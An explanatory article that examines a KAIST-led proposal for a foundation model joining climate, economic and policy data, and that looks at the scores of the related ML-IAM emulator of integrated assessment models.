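# The KAIST-led proposal for an AI foundation model for climate research

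## What was proposed in May 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

On 13 May 2026 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a university in Daejeon, South Korea, announced a proposal for a single artificial intelligence (AI) model that would analyse physical climate data together with data on the economy, energy and policy. Different groups of researchers now study these subjects with different models, and combining their results into advice for a government is slow. With the proposed model, users could ask one system questions that span these subjects, such as how extreme heat will change electricity demand.

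The announcement covers two separate works, only one of which is the proposal. The proposal, *Artificial intelligence to support cross-disciplinary climate change research* (Ou, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026), is a Comment, a short opinion piece in the journal *Nature Climate Change*. It describes a model that nobody has yet built, reports no training run or results, and calls the task "a grand challenge for the coming decade".

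The other work, *ML-IAM v1.0* by Shin, Lee and colleagues, explains how they built ML-IAM, a working program that imitates existing models of energy and the economy. ML-IAM does far less than the proposed model would. It uses figures such as population, economic output and carbon price to predict energy production from six sources and emissions of three greenhouse gases. It does not model weather, rising temperatures or the damage they cause.

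### Authors and dates

Asia Business Daily's news report of the announcement, *Predicting Climate Change with AI*, makes the two works easy to confuse. It describes an international team "led by" three KAIST professors, with partners at Peking University, Imperial College London, the Polytechnic University of Milan, the University of Maryland and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. That partner list fits the Comment, but the report later names Yen Shin, a master's student, as the first author of "this research". Shin is the first author of ML-IAM and had no part in the Comment. Names add to the confusion because the report's Jeon Haewon and Oh Hyeyeon appear in both papers as Haewon McJeon and Alice Oh.

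KAIST itself describes the work as "KAIST-led". The Comment has twelve authors. Yang Ou of Peking University is listed first, and the corresponding author, who answers for the paper, is Carlos Rodriguez-Pardo of the Polytechnic University of Milan and the CMCC Foundation, an Italian climate research centre. McJeon is listed last, a position often given to a senior researcher. Four of the twelve work at Peking University and three at KAIST (McJeon, Oh and S. Karthik Mukkavilli, who also works for the Mercuria Energy Group in Geneva). The other five work in Italy, Britain, Austria and the United States. This looks more like a joint paper with a strong KAIST share than one university's project, although the author list doesn't show whose idea it was.

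ML-IAM also has twelve authors, but all are at Korean institutions, nine at KAIST and three at Seoul National University. Only Oh and McJeon co-wrote both papers. McJeon models energy and emissions, and KAIST (2025) announced the professor's appointment as a lead author of the next assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

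ML-IAM is also the older of the two. Shin, McJeon and colleagues (2025) presented an early version at a workshop on climate change and machine learning at NeurIPS 2025, a large annual AI conference. The longer paper opened for public discussion on 9 January 2026 as a preprint at *Geoscientific Model Development*, a journal whose referees post their reports publicly. It was still a preprint when KAIST made its announcement in May. The Comment, by Ou and colleagues, followed in the spring. IIASA placed a copy in its repository on 28 April 2026, fifteen days before the announcement, labelled "In Press".

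### How climate research divides its work

Ou and colleagues sort climate research into three domains, each with its own tools: physical climate modelling, impact assessment, and technical and socio-economic analysis.

Physical modellers use Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice by solving physical equations on a global grid. Given a rising concentration of carbon dioxide, for example, a model calculates temperature, wind and rainfall in each grid cell, step by step, for decades ahead. Researchers in South Korea and Germany used one such model, AWI-CM3, to simulate the future climate at a resolution of 9 kilometres. The models behind the IPCC's reports typically work at 100 to 200 kilometres, according to the IBS Center for Climate Physics' *Earth's Future Climate at 9km Worldwide Resolution*. At that coarser scale, a coastal city and the mountains behind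 it may share one cell and therefore a single rainfall figure.

Impact researchers use projected temperature and rainfall from this kind of output to estimate effects on, for example, wheat yields or deaths in heatwaves.

The third domain relies heavily on integrated assessment models (IAMs). The IAMC's *The common Integrated Assessment Model (IAM) documentation*, which the modelling community maintains, defines their purpose as describing quantitatively the main processes in human and Earth systems and how they interact. The user of an IAM enters assumptions about population, economic growth, the cost of technologies and the price of carbon. The model then calculates how much the world would use of energy sources such as coal, gas and solar power, and what it would emit, usually in steps of five or ten years up to 2100. A high carbon price makes coal power expensive, so the model shifts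 electricity towards other sources and emissions fall. One widely used IAM, the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), also covers land and water. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States has developed GCAM for more than 20 years, and anyone may use it. The KAIST IAM Group is preparing a version for Korea.

A scenario is a set of assumptions about the future, together with the projection a model derives from them. KAIST IAM Group's *Current policies fall short of achieving the 2030 NDC* describes two scenarios for South Korea, from work by Hyuntae Choi, Sangin Park and McJeon on the country's climate pledges. They concluded that South Korea is unlikely to meet its 2030 emissions target under current policies, but that with stronger measures its greenhouse gas emissions could fall to 60% below the 2018 level by 2035. Each scenario gives the result that would follow if its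 assumptions held, not a forecast of what will happen. At most one of the two can come true, so nobody will be able to check both against events.

The three domains depend on each other's results. *Emulating the Global Change Analysis Model* (2024) describes how emissions scenarios from IAMs drive the projections of Earth system models, whose climate output goes back into GCAM and similar models to represent impacts. Ou and colleagues give the example of the two sets of pathways behind the IPCC's reports. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five storylines about how population, economies and technology might develop this century. The Representative Concentration Pathways are trajectories for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, each labelled with the extra heating it would cause by 2100, such as 4.5 watts per square metre.

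Several groups of researchers work in sequence to turn a storyline into an estimate of damage. IAM teams turn the storyline into figures for population and income, add a climate policy, and calculate emissions. Other researchers adjust the emissions so that every series matches the historical record at its start, then convert them into concentrations. Earth system modeling groups use the resulting data to run their simulations. Impact researchers then estimate how the simulated weather would affect farms, cities and health.

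A chain like this misses effects that run backwards. If a scenario leads to much hotter summers, people will buy air conditioners and use more electricity, which changes the emissions that the IAM team calculated at the beginning. To account for this properly, the teams would have to repeat the process with new emissions, perhaps more than once. In practice they often use something simpler. Ou and colleagues note that socio-economic models often work with simplified climate inputs, while fast programs for simulating the physical climate rarely account for human actions.

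### Why the hand-offs take time

Part of the delay is computing time. Shin and colleagues give the range for a single scenario in three well-known IAMs: half an hour to eight hours for GCAM, three to seven hours for REMIND, and three minutes to four hours for MESSAGEix. Some runs never reach a solution, and the modeller has to change something and start over. McJeon also points to long simulation times and high computing demands as obstacles for these models in KAIST IAM Group's *Using Deep Learning to Generate Key Variables in Global Mitigation Scenarios*, an account of earlier work with AI on emissions scenarios.

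But a few hours per run does not explain why a full exchange between the domains is so slow. Ou and colleagues put more weight on the models' inconsistent assumptions, different baselines and incompatible frameworks. Shin and colleagues found several such mismatches when they prepared data for ML-IAM from the AR6 Scenarios Database, a collection of 3,131 scenarios from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. The models start their projections in different years (typically 2010, 2015 or 2020), and the database does not record which, so the team had to look up the year in each model's documentation. The models also report different variables, and more than half of the variables appear in fewer than 10% of the scenarios.

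Differences in scale are another obstacle. Physical data on the atmosphere come on fine grids at intervals of hours, while IAM results are given for a country, a continent or the whole world at intervals of five or ten years. Researchers therefore have to decide where within a country emissions occur before an Earth system model can use them, and they must condense decades of simulated daily weather into a few numbers for an IAM. Both steps involve choices that another team might make differently. Ou and colleagues add that most of these workflows suit their original purpose but adapt poorly to a new region, sector or type of decision.

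Researchers who had no part in the Comment describe a similar problem. *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling* (Chang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on scenarios, climate simulation, impacts and damages and found it fragmented across disciplines. The review recommends closer links between IAMs and studies of observed data, so it supports the Comment's account of the problem but not its proposed solution.

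The case for a shared model depends on the main problem being mismatched assumptions and scales, because faster programs would not resolve the disagreements these cause between teams. If the main problem is instead computing time, a fast imitation of each existing model would help a lot, and ML-IAM is a program of that type.

### Emulators and foundation models

An emulator is a fast imitation of a slower model. Developers build one by fitting a program to many runs of the slow model until the same inputs produce nearly the same outputs. ML-IAM emulates many IAMs at once and produces results for 2,000 scenarios in 50 seconds.

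Climate scientists used fast substitutes for Earth system models long before the current interest in AI. MAGICC, a well-known example, uses simplified equations for the physical processes to estimate global warming from emissions in a small fraction of the time an Earth system model needs. A referee of *ML-IAM v1.0* asked for a clear distinction between such programs and those that learn their rules from data, because programs like MAGICC represent the physical processes directly, while ML-IAM relies only on patterns in its training data.

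An emulator's results can be wrong because it doesn't match the slow model or because the slow model itself is wrong about the world. Tests of emulators usually measure only the first kind of error. For example, if an IAM is wrong about how quickly power companies will replace coal plants, an emulator that reproduces the IAM perfectly will make the same error and still get a perfect test score.

Ou and colleagues define a foundation model as a self-supervised system that learns from varied datasets and can then serve a wide range of uses. "Self-supervised" means that the model learns without anyone labeling the data by hand. It receives part of a record, predicts the missing part, and adjusts its internal settings according to the error. Developers then adapt the model to particular tasks, using much less data than they would need to train a new model for each one.

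The Comment's example is Aurora, which can predict weather, air quality, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. A more recent example, ESFM, was developed by a Swiss-led team and combines several sources of weather and climate data and fills gaps in them. In EPFL's *New AI closes data gaps and shows how extreme weather emerges*, the atmospheric scientist Sebastian Schemm says that ESFM is neither a classical climate model nor a forecasting system, and calls it "a flexible foundation for a wide range of tasks".

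Both examples are somewhat encouraging for the proposal because they show that one model can serve several purposes. But those purposes all involve physical systems, such as air quality and ocean waves, which obey physical laws and have been measured extensively. The climate foundation model proposed in the Comment would also have to cover investment decisions and carbon taxes, which are a different kind of subject with far less data.

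### Two ways to test a model

Researchers usually use a held-out test to measure how well a program predicts cases it was not trained on. They set aside part of the data at random, train the program on the rest, and compare its predictions with the data they set aside. Shin and colleagues had 23,365 series, each containing one model's projection for one region in one scenario. They trained ML-IAM on 80% of the series, used 10% to choose its settings, and kept the remaining 10% for the test. They kept each series whole within one group so that ML-IAM could not train on the later years of a series it would be tested on.

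A held-out test shows whether the program has learned more than a list of past answers. But because the division is random, the test cases resemble the training cases. If carbon prices in a database run from 0 to 500 dollars a tonne, a held-out case might have a price of 210 dollars, and the training data will probably contain prices of 200 and 220. The program can do well by estimating a value between the results for those two prices.

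An out-of-range test uses conditions unlike any in the training data. In the same example, researchers might ask about a price of 1,000 dollars, which has a neighbour on one side only, so the program has to extend a pattern beyond the data. Another referee of ML-IAM v1.0 asked for such tests and suggested new combinations of policies, extreme paths of economic growth, and technology costs that the training data do not contain. Without them, the referee wrote, the paper should at least state that the emulator is valid only within the range of its training scenarios.

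Governments ask both types of question. A government comparing moderate carbon prices, which modellers have tried hundreds of times, has some reason to trust a model with a good held-out score. But if it is considering a policy that no modeller has tried, in a climate warmer than any on record, it needs a model that stays accurate outside the range of its training data.

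## The argument for one shared model, and how it would work

Ou and colleagues blame the slow exchange between the three domains on fragmented work, mismatched assumptions and workflows that adapt poorly to new questions. They propose a foundation model in which all three domains share one internal representation of the data. Once the model had learned how extreme temperatures relate to electricity use, for example, people could apply that knowledge to many questions without building a new chain of models for each.

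Others have tried to join the domains before. The Comment mentions PRIMA, a platform for regional modelling, and attributes its limits to rigid design and a shortage of computing power. The case for trying again therefore rests on the belief that AI removes these obstacles. Whether it does depends on how much of the difficulty of joining the domains comes from slow computing.

### What a shared model could fix

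Faster computing would help most with fragmentation. If researchers could calculate each round of the feedback between hotter summers, air conditioning and emissions in seconds, they could repeat the calculation until the results stopped changing.

Speed alone doesn't justify a single model, because researchers could link fast emulators of the existing models and the loop might run just as quickly. A shared model would do better only if it captured relationships that are lost when emulators exchange a few summary numbers. For instance, a climate emulator might pass on the average summer temperature, although peak electricity demand depends on the hottest few afternoons. A shared model would plausibly keep more of this detail, but Ou and colleagues don't compare the two approaches.

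Some inconsistent assumptions are differences in bookkeeping, such as start years, units and variable names. Somebody has to reconcile these before training a shared model, but after that every user benefits. The others are real disagreements among modellers about things nobody knows for certain, such as how fast solar power will get cheaper and how much wind power a grid can take.

*Climate ambition, background scenario or the model* (Al Khourdajie, Skea and Green, 2024), which shares an author with the Comment, measures how much this disagreement matters. The researchers examined 126 runs of six IAMs from a single comparison project, in which the teams worked from the same five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. For each result, such as the amount of wind power in 2060, they calculated how much of the variation between runs came from the climate target, the pathway and the choice of IAM. To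 do this, they fitted regressions with every combination of the three factors and credited each factor with the average improvement in fit from adding it.

The climate target explained much of the variation in fossil fuel use. The pathway, with its assumptions about population and income, mattered most for total energy use by the end of the century. But the variation in wind, solar and hydropower came largely from differences between the IAMs. The teams used common pathways, so a shared set of inputs would not remove this variation.

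Developers who train one model on all these runs would have to decide how to treat the conflicts. If the model learned the average, it might project a future that no IAM supports. Al Khourdajie and colleagues found that hydrogen reaches a large scale in only a few combinations of IAM and scenario. If nine runs projected no hydrogen use in 2080 and a tenth projected 100 units, the average would be 10 units, which matches none of the runs. Alternatively, developers could label each training run with the IAM that produced it, as Shin and colleagues did for ML-IAM, and let users request a result in the style of each IAM. Users would then see the disagreement much sooner than they do today, but they would still have to choose between the answers.

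A foundation model should help most with slow adaptation, because developers can adjust it to new tasks. But some questions concern things missing from the training data. Ou and colleagues point out that governments combine taxes, land-use rules, adaptation measures and support for innovation, while modellers usually reduce all this to a few simple levers such as a carbon price. Such scenarios contain many carbon prices but perhaps no building codes. If a minister asked whether to require shutters on new apartment blocks, a model trained on these scenarios would have no relevant data to draw on.

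### From raw data to a shared latent space

Ou and colleagues present their design in one diagram and a few paragraphs. They give no equations and don't state how much data the model would need, what exactly developers would train it to predict, or what it would cost. Readers have to turn to the machine-learning papers behind designs of this type to learn how the parts might work.

The Comment gives the example of how extreme heat affects electricity demand and the spread of clean energy. A ministry might want to know how much electricity a region would use in each hour of a severe heatwave in the 2040s, and what it should build to cope. Ou and colleagues say the answer has to combine projections of extreme weather, the energy use of buildings, the vulnerability of different groups of people and the behaviour of investors.

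These inputs come in different forms. The weather projections are hourly maps. Building energy use might be a series of meter readings, and vulnerability might be a table of residents' ages and incomes by district. Evidence on investment would come partly from IAM scenarios and partly from policy indicators, such as the carbon price and renewable energy targets.

An encoder is a program that turns one kind of input into a fixed-length list of numbers. A week of hourly temperatures on a 100-by-100 grid contains 1.68 million values, which an encoder might compress into 500. A second encoder would turn the district table into another list of 500. Training adjusts the encoders until related inputs produce similar lists. The space of all possible lists is the shared latent space, a common numerical representation for different kinds of data. In this space, the weather map of a heatwave and the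 meter readings from the same week should lie close together, although the raw data look nothing alike.

The Comment cites *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models* (2019), in which Shi, Siddharth and colleagues built a small model of this type. They trained it on images of handwritten digits, each paired with a photograph of the same digit in a house number. Each type of image had its own encoder and its own decoder, which turns a list of numbers back into an image. After training, the model could take a handwritten 3 and generate a picture of a 3 as it might appear on a house. The latent space represented the digit, which both images shared, separately from features particular to each image, such as colour or style. The researchers also applied the method to photographs of birds and written descriptions of them.

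This supports the general idea, but under unusually convenient conditions. Every training example was a matched pair, and Shi and colleagues assumed that the different kinds of data were about equally complex. Matched data exist for heat and electricity because weather stations and power companies have recorded the same days for years. No such data exist for future weather and investment decisions, such as those of 2045. Developers would have to take these pairs from simulations, and the pairs would be only as good as the models that produced them.

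Trouble also arises when many different inputs of one kind correspond to a single input of another. *Mixture-of-experts VAEs can disregard variation in surjective multimodal data* (2022) found that models like the one by Shi and colleagues can lose variation in such data. Annual electricity statistics would create this problem, because the same yearly total could result from a mild summer with one terrible week or from a summer that was moderately warm throughout. If the model has to reconstruct the weather from the yearly total alone, its safest guess is an average of the two summers, which loses the terrible week the ministry was asking about. Hourly data or a different design might avoid the problem, and the Comment doesn't specify a particular version.

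Even the physical sciences do not yet have a common representation of the Earth. *Foundation models in Earth system science* (Ju, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviews foundation models in six fields, including geology, oceanography and atmospheric science. It lists fragmented representations among the remaining problems and recommends work on a unified one. The proposed climate foundation model would need such a representation and have to extend it to economics and policy.

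### The router and the experts

After the encoders have done their work, a router sends each input to a few specialised sub-models, known as experts, and combines their answers. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wrote it as a weighted sum, which is the standard formula:

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

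Here x is the input, y is the combined output, E₁(x) is the output of expert 1, and G₁(x) is the weight that the router gives to expert 1 for this input. The router calculates a score for every expert, keeps the few highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1. All other experts get a weight of zero, so the computer doesn't have to run them. The largest language model in one of the paper's experiments had 4,096 experts and used only four for each input.

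Suppose that, on a very hot afternoon, the router keeps two experts. One has specialised in cooling and has a score of 1.39, while the other has specialised in ordinary electricity use and has a score of 0. The router raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 4 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. The weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2. If the cooling expert puts demand at 90 gigawatts and the other expert puts it at 70, the combined output is:

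0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 gigawatts

On a mild day, the cooling expert would get a much lower weight. In a real model, the experts would probably produce lists of numbers in the latent space instead of gigawatts, but the same arithmetic would apply to each number.

Shi and colleagues also use the term "mixture of experts", but their model has no router. It has one expert for each kind of data and gives every expert the same fixed weight.

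Experts don't necessarily match academic disciplines. Shazeer and colleagues trained the router and experts together, and the experts came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning. The router also tended to pick the same few experts, which then received more training and became more likely to be picked again. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for uneven use. But a climate model would have far more weather data than policy data, so spreading the work evenly might turn most of the experts into weather experts.

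The router learns whatever weights reduce errors on the training data, so a high weight does not show that an expert's projections are correct. If two experts reflected rival views of how quickly investors will abandon coal, the router would give more weight to the one that better matched existing scenarios for 2050, which are themselves model outputs.

### Equations as experts

Ou and colleagues add that some experts could contain simplified climate equations rather than being purely neural. The standard formula allows this because, as Shazeer and colleagues note, experts in principle only have to accept inputs of the same size and produce outputs of the same size. Shazeer and colleagues used only neural networks as experts in their own work.

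One candidate is the near-proportional relationship between global warming and the total carbon dioxide emitted over time. Al Khourdajie and colleagues explain that IAM teams use this relationship to turn climate goals into carbon budgets. In symbols, T = kC, where T is the warming, C is the total emitted and k is a constant. If k is 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, another half a trillion tonnes adds about 0.23°C. An expert built around this equation would need one translation step to extract the emissions from the latent list and another to put the calculated warming back in.

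Developers write the equation themselves instead of having the model learn it from training data, so it will give a sensible answer for emissions somewhat beyond the training range, where a neural network might not. But the equation yields only a global average. To estimate the temperature in one city on its hottest afternoon, the model would need a more detailed expert, which might well be a neural network again.

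Mixing the experts' outputs can also undo the benefit of including a physical equation. If the equation gives 2.0°C of warming, a neural expert gives 2.6°C, and the router weights them equally, the output is 2.3°C, which contradicts the equation. Developers could let the equation override the other experts on the quantities it covers, or penalise contradictions during training, which would make them rarer but not rule them out. Ou and colleagues write that physics-informed components can preserve physical consistency, but they don't explain how they would enforce it. Ju and colleagues still list physical inconsistency among the unsolved problems of Earth science models. There is no comparably reliable equation for the behaviour of investors.

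### Decoders, outputs and reuse

Decoders turn the combined result into outputs people can use. For the heat example, Ou and colleagues mention demand forecasts, infrastructure plans and evaluations of adaptation strategies. One decoder might produce the hourly demand curve, with its peak of 86 gigawatts. Another might list the grid connections and storage sites that would meet this peak, and a third might compare ways to lower it, such as insulating homes. All three would start from the same latent description of the heatwave. This would be an improvement because the people who forecast demand and the people who plan the grid may use different climate projections today.

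A shared model would not guarantee that the outputs agree. One decoder could still forecast a peak of 86 gigawatts while another planned a grid for 80. Shi and colleagues treated agreement between outputs as something to test, and the developers of a climate model would have to do the same. The Comment also describes a path from inputs to outputs but not from outputs back to inputs, so it does not explain how the model would capture the air-conditioning loop.

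Ou and colleagues call reusability the crucial advantage of the design. One of their follow-up questions is how heatwaves and drought together affect the trade-off between water and energy. To answer it, developers could keep the weather encoder and whatever the model had learned about temperature extremes and the grid's weak points. They would probably add an encoder for river flows and reservoir levels, an expert on water, and a decoder for results such as how much water is left for farms.

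However, some of what the model learned from earlier data might mislead it during a drought. Drought reduces hydropower, and power stations that draw cooling water from rivers may have to cut their output just as demand peaks. If the original data came from summers with full rivers, the model's estimates of demand would probably still hold, but its estimates of supply would be too high. Developers would therefore have to test the model on heat and drought together, not just heat.

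### The difficulties that the authors name

Ou and colleagues devote much of their short article to obstacles. The most basic is a lack of correct answers for a model to learn from. Forecasters can check a prediction of tomorrow's weather a day later. But if a country subsidises heat pumps, researchers can observe its emissions with the subsidy, not what they would have been without it. The authors ask what would count as "ground truth" in such a counterfactual world. They add that researchers have rarely evaluated systematically how particular policies lead to results, which leaves little historical data for training.

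Self-supervised training doesn't solve this problem. Developers could hide the figure for solar power in an IAM scenario and train the model to predict it from the other figures. The model would learn which values tend to occur together, and could describe what scenarios with a high carbon price usually look like. But a minister wants to know what a higher carbon price would cause. If the modellers who assume high carbon prices also tend to assume cheap solar panels, the model may attribute the effect of the cheap panels to the carbon price.

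The proposal also leaves the model's aim open. The model could simulate plausible transitions, search for new solutions, or estimate probabilities where the evidence allows. For many long-term questions, nobody can sensibly estimate the odds, so the model could only compare how strategies perform across different futures. Each aim calls for different training and a different measure of success.

Data are another obstacle. The sources differ in scale, structure and uncertainty, and Ou and colleagues doubt that current AI designs are modular enough to reconcile them. They also note that successes elsewhere in science, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, often depended on massive datasets, some of them synthetic. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues used 829 million words in one experiment, and doubted that the labels of 600,000 images could adequately train a model with millions of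 adjustable values. Training methods have improved since then, but Shin and colleagues had only 23,365 series from the AR6 Scenarios Database. The scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests, because over 90% of the model runs in the database assume the same middle-of-the-road pathway, according to Al Khourdajie and colleagues. Developers could run IAMs to generate more data, but the new data would carry the same disputed assumptions.

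Uncertainty also grows as results pass from one domain to the next. Suppose a future heatwave will be 3 to 5°C hotter than a normal summer week, and each degree adds 1.5 to 2.5 gigawatts of electricity demand. The extra demand is then between 4.5 and 12.5 gigawatts. A single best estimate of 8 would hide this range from the people deciding how many power stations to build. Ou and colleagues want the shared model to account for measurement errors, uncertain values within each model and differences in how the models are built, and expect this to require new methods.

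The KAIST-led team also sees an opportunity in a fast model, which would let researchers explore far more combinations of assumptions than they can now. This is true of assumptions that users can vary, but the shared model would probably inherit any error common to the IAMs in its training data. Users could then mistake close agreement among ten thousand runs for a reason to be confident in the results.

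The authors stress that people need to be able to interpret a model that informs important decisions. Al Khourdajie and colleagues note that critics already often call IAMs "black boxes". A latent space would be harder to interpret in one way, because a modeller can look up the assumed cost of solar panels in an IAM, but a single number in a list of 500 usually has no meaning that anyone can name. Ou and colleagues suggest research on causal deep learning, which aims to separate causes from correlations, as part of the answer.

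Finally, they argue that access, equity and control may matter as much as the technical problems. They call for open governance, clear accountability and participation from different disciplines and regions. A shared model gives particular reason to worry about this. Governments can now compare the results of several IAMs from separate teams and question a surprising result from one of them. If many governments came to rely on one model, its builders' choices about data would affect all of them, and there would be fewer independent results to expose an error.

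Partly for these reasons, Ou and colleagues present the model as an extension of IAMs and Earth system models, not a replacement. The older models' simulations would be some of its inputs, so research teams would have to keep running and improving those models, and retrain the shared model when they changed. The authors caution that their model is not "an imminent breakthrough" and suggest starting with prototypes and a staged series of practical uses.

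### The proposal in the news

Asia Business Daily reported that the team "implemented" a mixture of experts within the model and that combining physics-based and statistical modules "enhances predictive accuracy and reliability". But the Comment shows the mixture of experts only as a diagram, and the model has not been built, so there is no evidence that it improves accuracy. The authors claim only that such a design could keep a future system's results physically consistent.

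The newspaper also says that KAIST's emulator, ML-IAM, "actually implements this framework", but ML-IAM has no shared latent space, router or physical climate inputs. Its best version consists of decision trees, and Shin and colleagues mention physics-informed neural networks only as a possible improvement. One could fairly call ML-IAM an early step in the same direction, since it shows that a single program can imitate many IAMs quickly. McJeon's remark in the article that the emulator could support "near real-time policy analysis" fits that narrower description.

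The Comment reports no experiment, but it identifies a real problem, and encoders, routers and shared latent spaces have worked separately in earlier studies on digits, birds and text. This makes the proposal reasonable to try. It doesn't show that the parts would work together on climate and economic data, or that one shared model would beat a set of linked emulators trained on the same carefully matched data.

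Researchers could compare the two systems directly on the heat example, because power companies measure demand. They could train both on past summers except the hottest, then see which better predicted electricity use in those hottest summers. They cannot yet run such a check for investment decisions in the 2040s, and a good score on past heatwaves would be little evidence of how well either system predicts those decisions.

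## The test of KAIST's working emulator, ML-IAM

ML-IAM is the only one of the two works in KAIST's announcement that has test results. They relate only to the part of the proposed climate foundation model that would handle energy and the economy. Because ML-IAM leaves out the physical climate, its scores can't show whether one program can connect weather with electricity demand or investment. They do give some idea of how well machine learning works on the output of IAMs, which the proposed model would also have to learn from.

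### The AR6 Scenarios Database

Shin and colleagues trained and tested ML-IAM entirely on the AR6 Scenarios Database, which came out in 2022. Its 3,131 scenarios come from 188 model versions in more than 95 families, each consisting of the versions of one IAM, such as the successive releases of GCAM. Researchers who study land use, water, biodiversity and air pollution also use such scenarios, and the database has more than 200 citations.

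IIASA, which hosts the database, lets anyone download it but restricts republication, and this nearly stopped the peer review of ML-IAM. The journal requires authors to place their data in a permanent public archive. On 11 February 2026 its executive editor, Juan Antonio Añel, told Shin and colleagues that their archive entry for the database only linked to IIASA's website, and that the review could not continue until they fixed this. McJeon replied two days later that the data belonged to others. IIASA publishes the database under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which normally lets anyone share a work if they credit its makers, but IIASA's terms of use forbid republishing a substantial part without written permission.

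Añel objected that IIASA did not appear to have a published policy for preserving data over decades and that such restrictions make studies harder to replicate. The editor still accepted a restricted copy on Zenodo, a public research archive, and McJeon agreed to remove all links to IIASA's site from the paper. The developers of the proposed foundation model would need data from many more owners and could run into the same problem with each.

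### Inputs and outputs

The database doesn't label which variables are inputs to an IAM and which are its results, and confusing the two can ruin a test of an emulator. If an emulator's developers gave it a scenario's coal consumption as an input, it could calculate the carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions almost directly. It would score very well but be of little use, because someone with a new scenario doesn't know its coal consumption yet.

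To prevent this, Shin and colleagues had experts review the 539 variables that appear in more than 20% of the scenarios. The experts picked 42 that IAMs consistently treat as inputs. Of these, 37 describe technologies: the construction costs, fixed running costs, efficiency and lifetime of various types of power plant, and the capital cost of making hydrogen with electricity. The other five are population, two measures of economic output (GDP), the carbon price and cereal yields.

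The nine outputs are primary energy from coal, gas, oil, nuclear, solar and wind, and emissions of CO₂, methane and nitrous oxide. Hydropower and biomass are not included, and the emissions are totals, not broken down by sectors such as transport and farming. To estimate the resulting warming, a user would have to put the emissions into a climate program such as MAGICC, which also needs figures for other pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide.

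Two labels, one for the region and one for the model family, accompany the 42 inputs. The family label lets users choose which IAM to imitate and could also help correct the biases of individual IAMs. Shin and colleagues hope to correct these biases through mixed-effects modelling, a statistical method that separates a common effect from differences between groups. Here, it would estimate how a higher carbon price changes emissions in general and how far each IAM departs from that. The method works best when every IAM has run every scenario, but the database has many gaps, so the team suggests filling them with ML-IAM's predictions. These values would be guesses about runs that no IAM team made, and the held-out test checks them only partly because it consists of runs that the teams chose to make.

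The team dropped records that lacked an output or more than 60% of the inputs, so a record could remain with up to 25 of its 42 inputs blank. They also removed the years before each IAM's projection began, because those figures are observations. This left the 23,365 series described earlier. Each is short, with 16 to 18 five-year steps. About 70% of the data points describe large regions, from a tenth of the world to all of it, and 30% describe single countries.

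### How ML-IAM produces a projection

ML-IAM works through a scenario five years at a time. If a series starts in 2020, the best version of ML-IAM predicts 2030 using the inputs for 2030 and the values from 2020 and 2025. It then predicts 2035 using the inputs for 2035, the values from 2025, and its own predictions for 2030. It continues in this way until 2100.

During training, the program always receives the IAM's true values for the earlier years. In the test, it gets true values only at the start and must then rely on its own predictions. This makes the test harder because errors can build up. If each step overshot by 2%, the 15 steps from 2030 to 2100 would leave the last prediction about 35% too high. Shin and colleagues deserve credit for this test, because it matches how people would use the program.

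The team compared three types of machine learning. One of them, XGBoost, adds up the results of many decision trees. A tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the carbon price is above 100 dollars, that ends in a number. If the first tree gives 30 and the true value is 36, the second tree is trained to predict the error of 6. It might give 4, which leaves an error of 2 for later trees to reduce. Shin and colleagues tried versions with 50 to 300 trees and up to ten questions in a chain.

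Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a type of neural network that processes a series in order and carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network calculates how much of the memory to keep, how much to replace and how much to use for the current prediction.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) is a newer and more complicated neural network. It uses attention, which calculates how relevant each earlier step is to the prediction, and other components select the most useful inputs. It is designed for forecasts that combine fixed labels, such as a region, with values that change over time.

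The three models also handle missing data differently. XGBoost accepts blanks because each split in its decision trees has a default branch for missing values. The neural networks need a number for every input, so the team filled each gap with the variable's median in the training data and added a marker showing that the value was missing.

### The scores

XGBoost did best, with an average R² of 0.970 across the nine outputs. Shin and colleagues had reported 0.98 for it in their workshop version. The preprint gives these results for the held-out test:

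| Output | XGBoost | LSTM | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.966 | 0.911 | −0.169 |
| Gas | 0.977 | 0.958 | 0.351 |
| Oil | 0.985 | 0.963 | 0.380 |
| Solar | 0.978 | 0.960 | 0.190 |
| Wind | 0.976 | 0.960 | 0.285 |
| Nuclear | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.449 |
| CO₂ | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.301 |
| Methane | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.422 |
| Nitrous oxide | 0.992 | 0.970 | 0.373 |
| Average | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.287 |

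XGBoost and LSTM both predicted nuclear power less accurately than any other output. A plausible reason is that nuclear power depends heavily on whether governments ban or support it, and none of the 42 inputs records such decisions. Shin and colleagues regret that the database rarely includes policy inputs such as phase-out dates and subsidies.

XGBoost's somewhat better scores in the table aren't directly comparable with LSTM's, because the two models did slightly different tasks. XGBoost received the IAM's own figures for the first ten years of each series and predicted only the years after that. The best version of LSTM used no earlier values and predicted from the first year. A user with a new scenario would have to find starting values for XGBoost but not for LSTM.

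ML-IAM runs 2,000 scenarios in 50 seconds, or 25 milliseconds each. A GCAM run takes 72,000 to 1.15 million times as long, but it calculates far more and balances supply and demand across all its regions. ML-IAM also has only nine outputs, far fewer than the 539 variables the experts reviewed. It isn't clear whether each of the 2,000 scenarios covers one region or all of them. If each covers one, a projection for the world and ten regions would take about 0.3 seconds, still far less time than a GCAM run.

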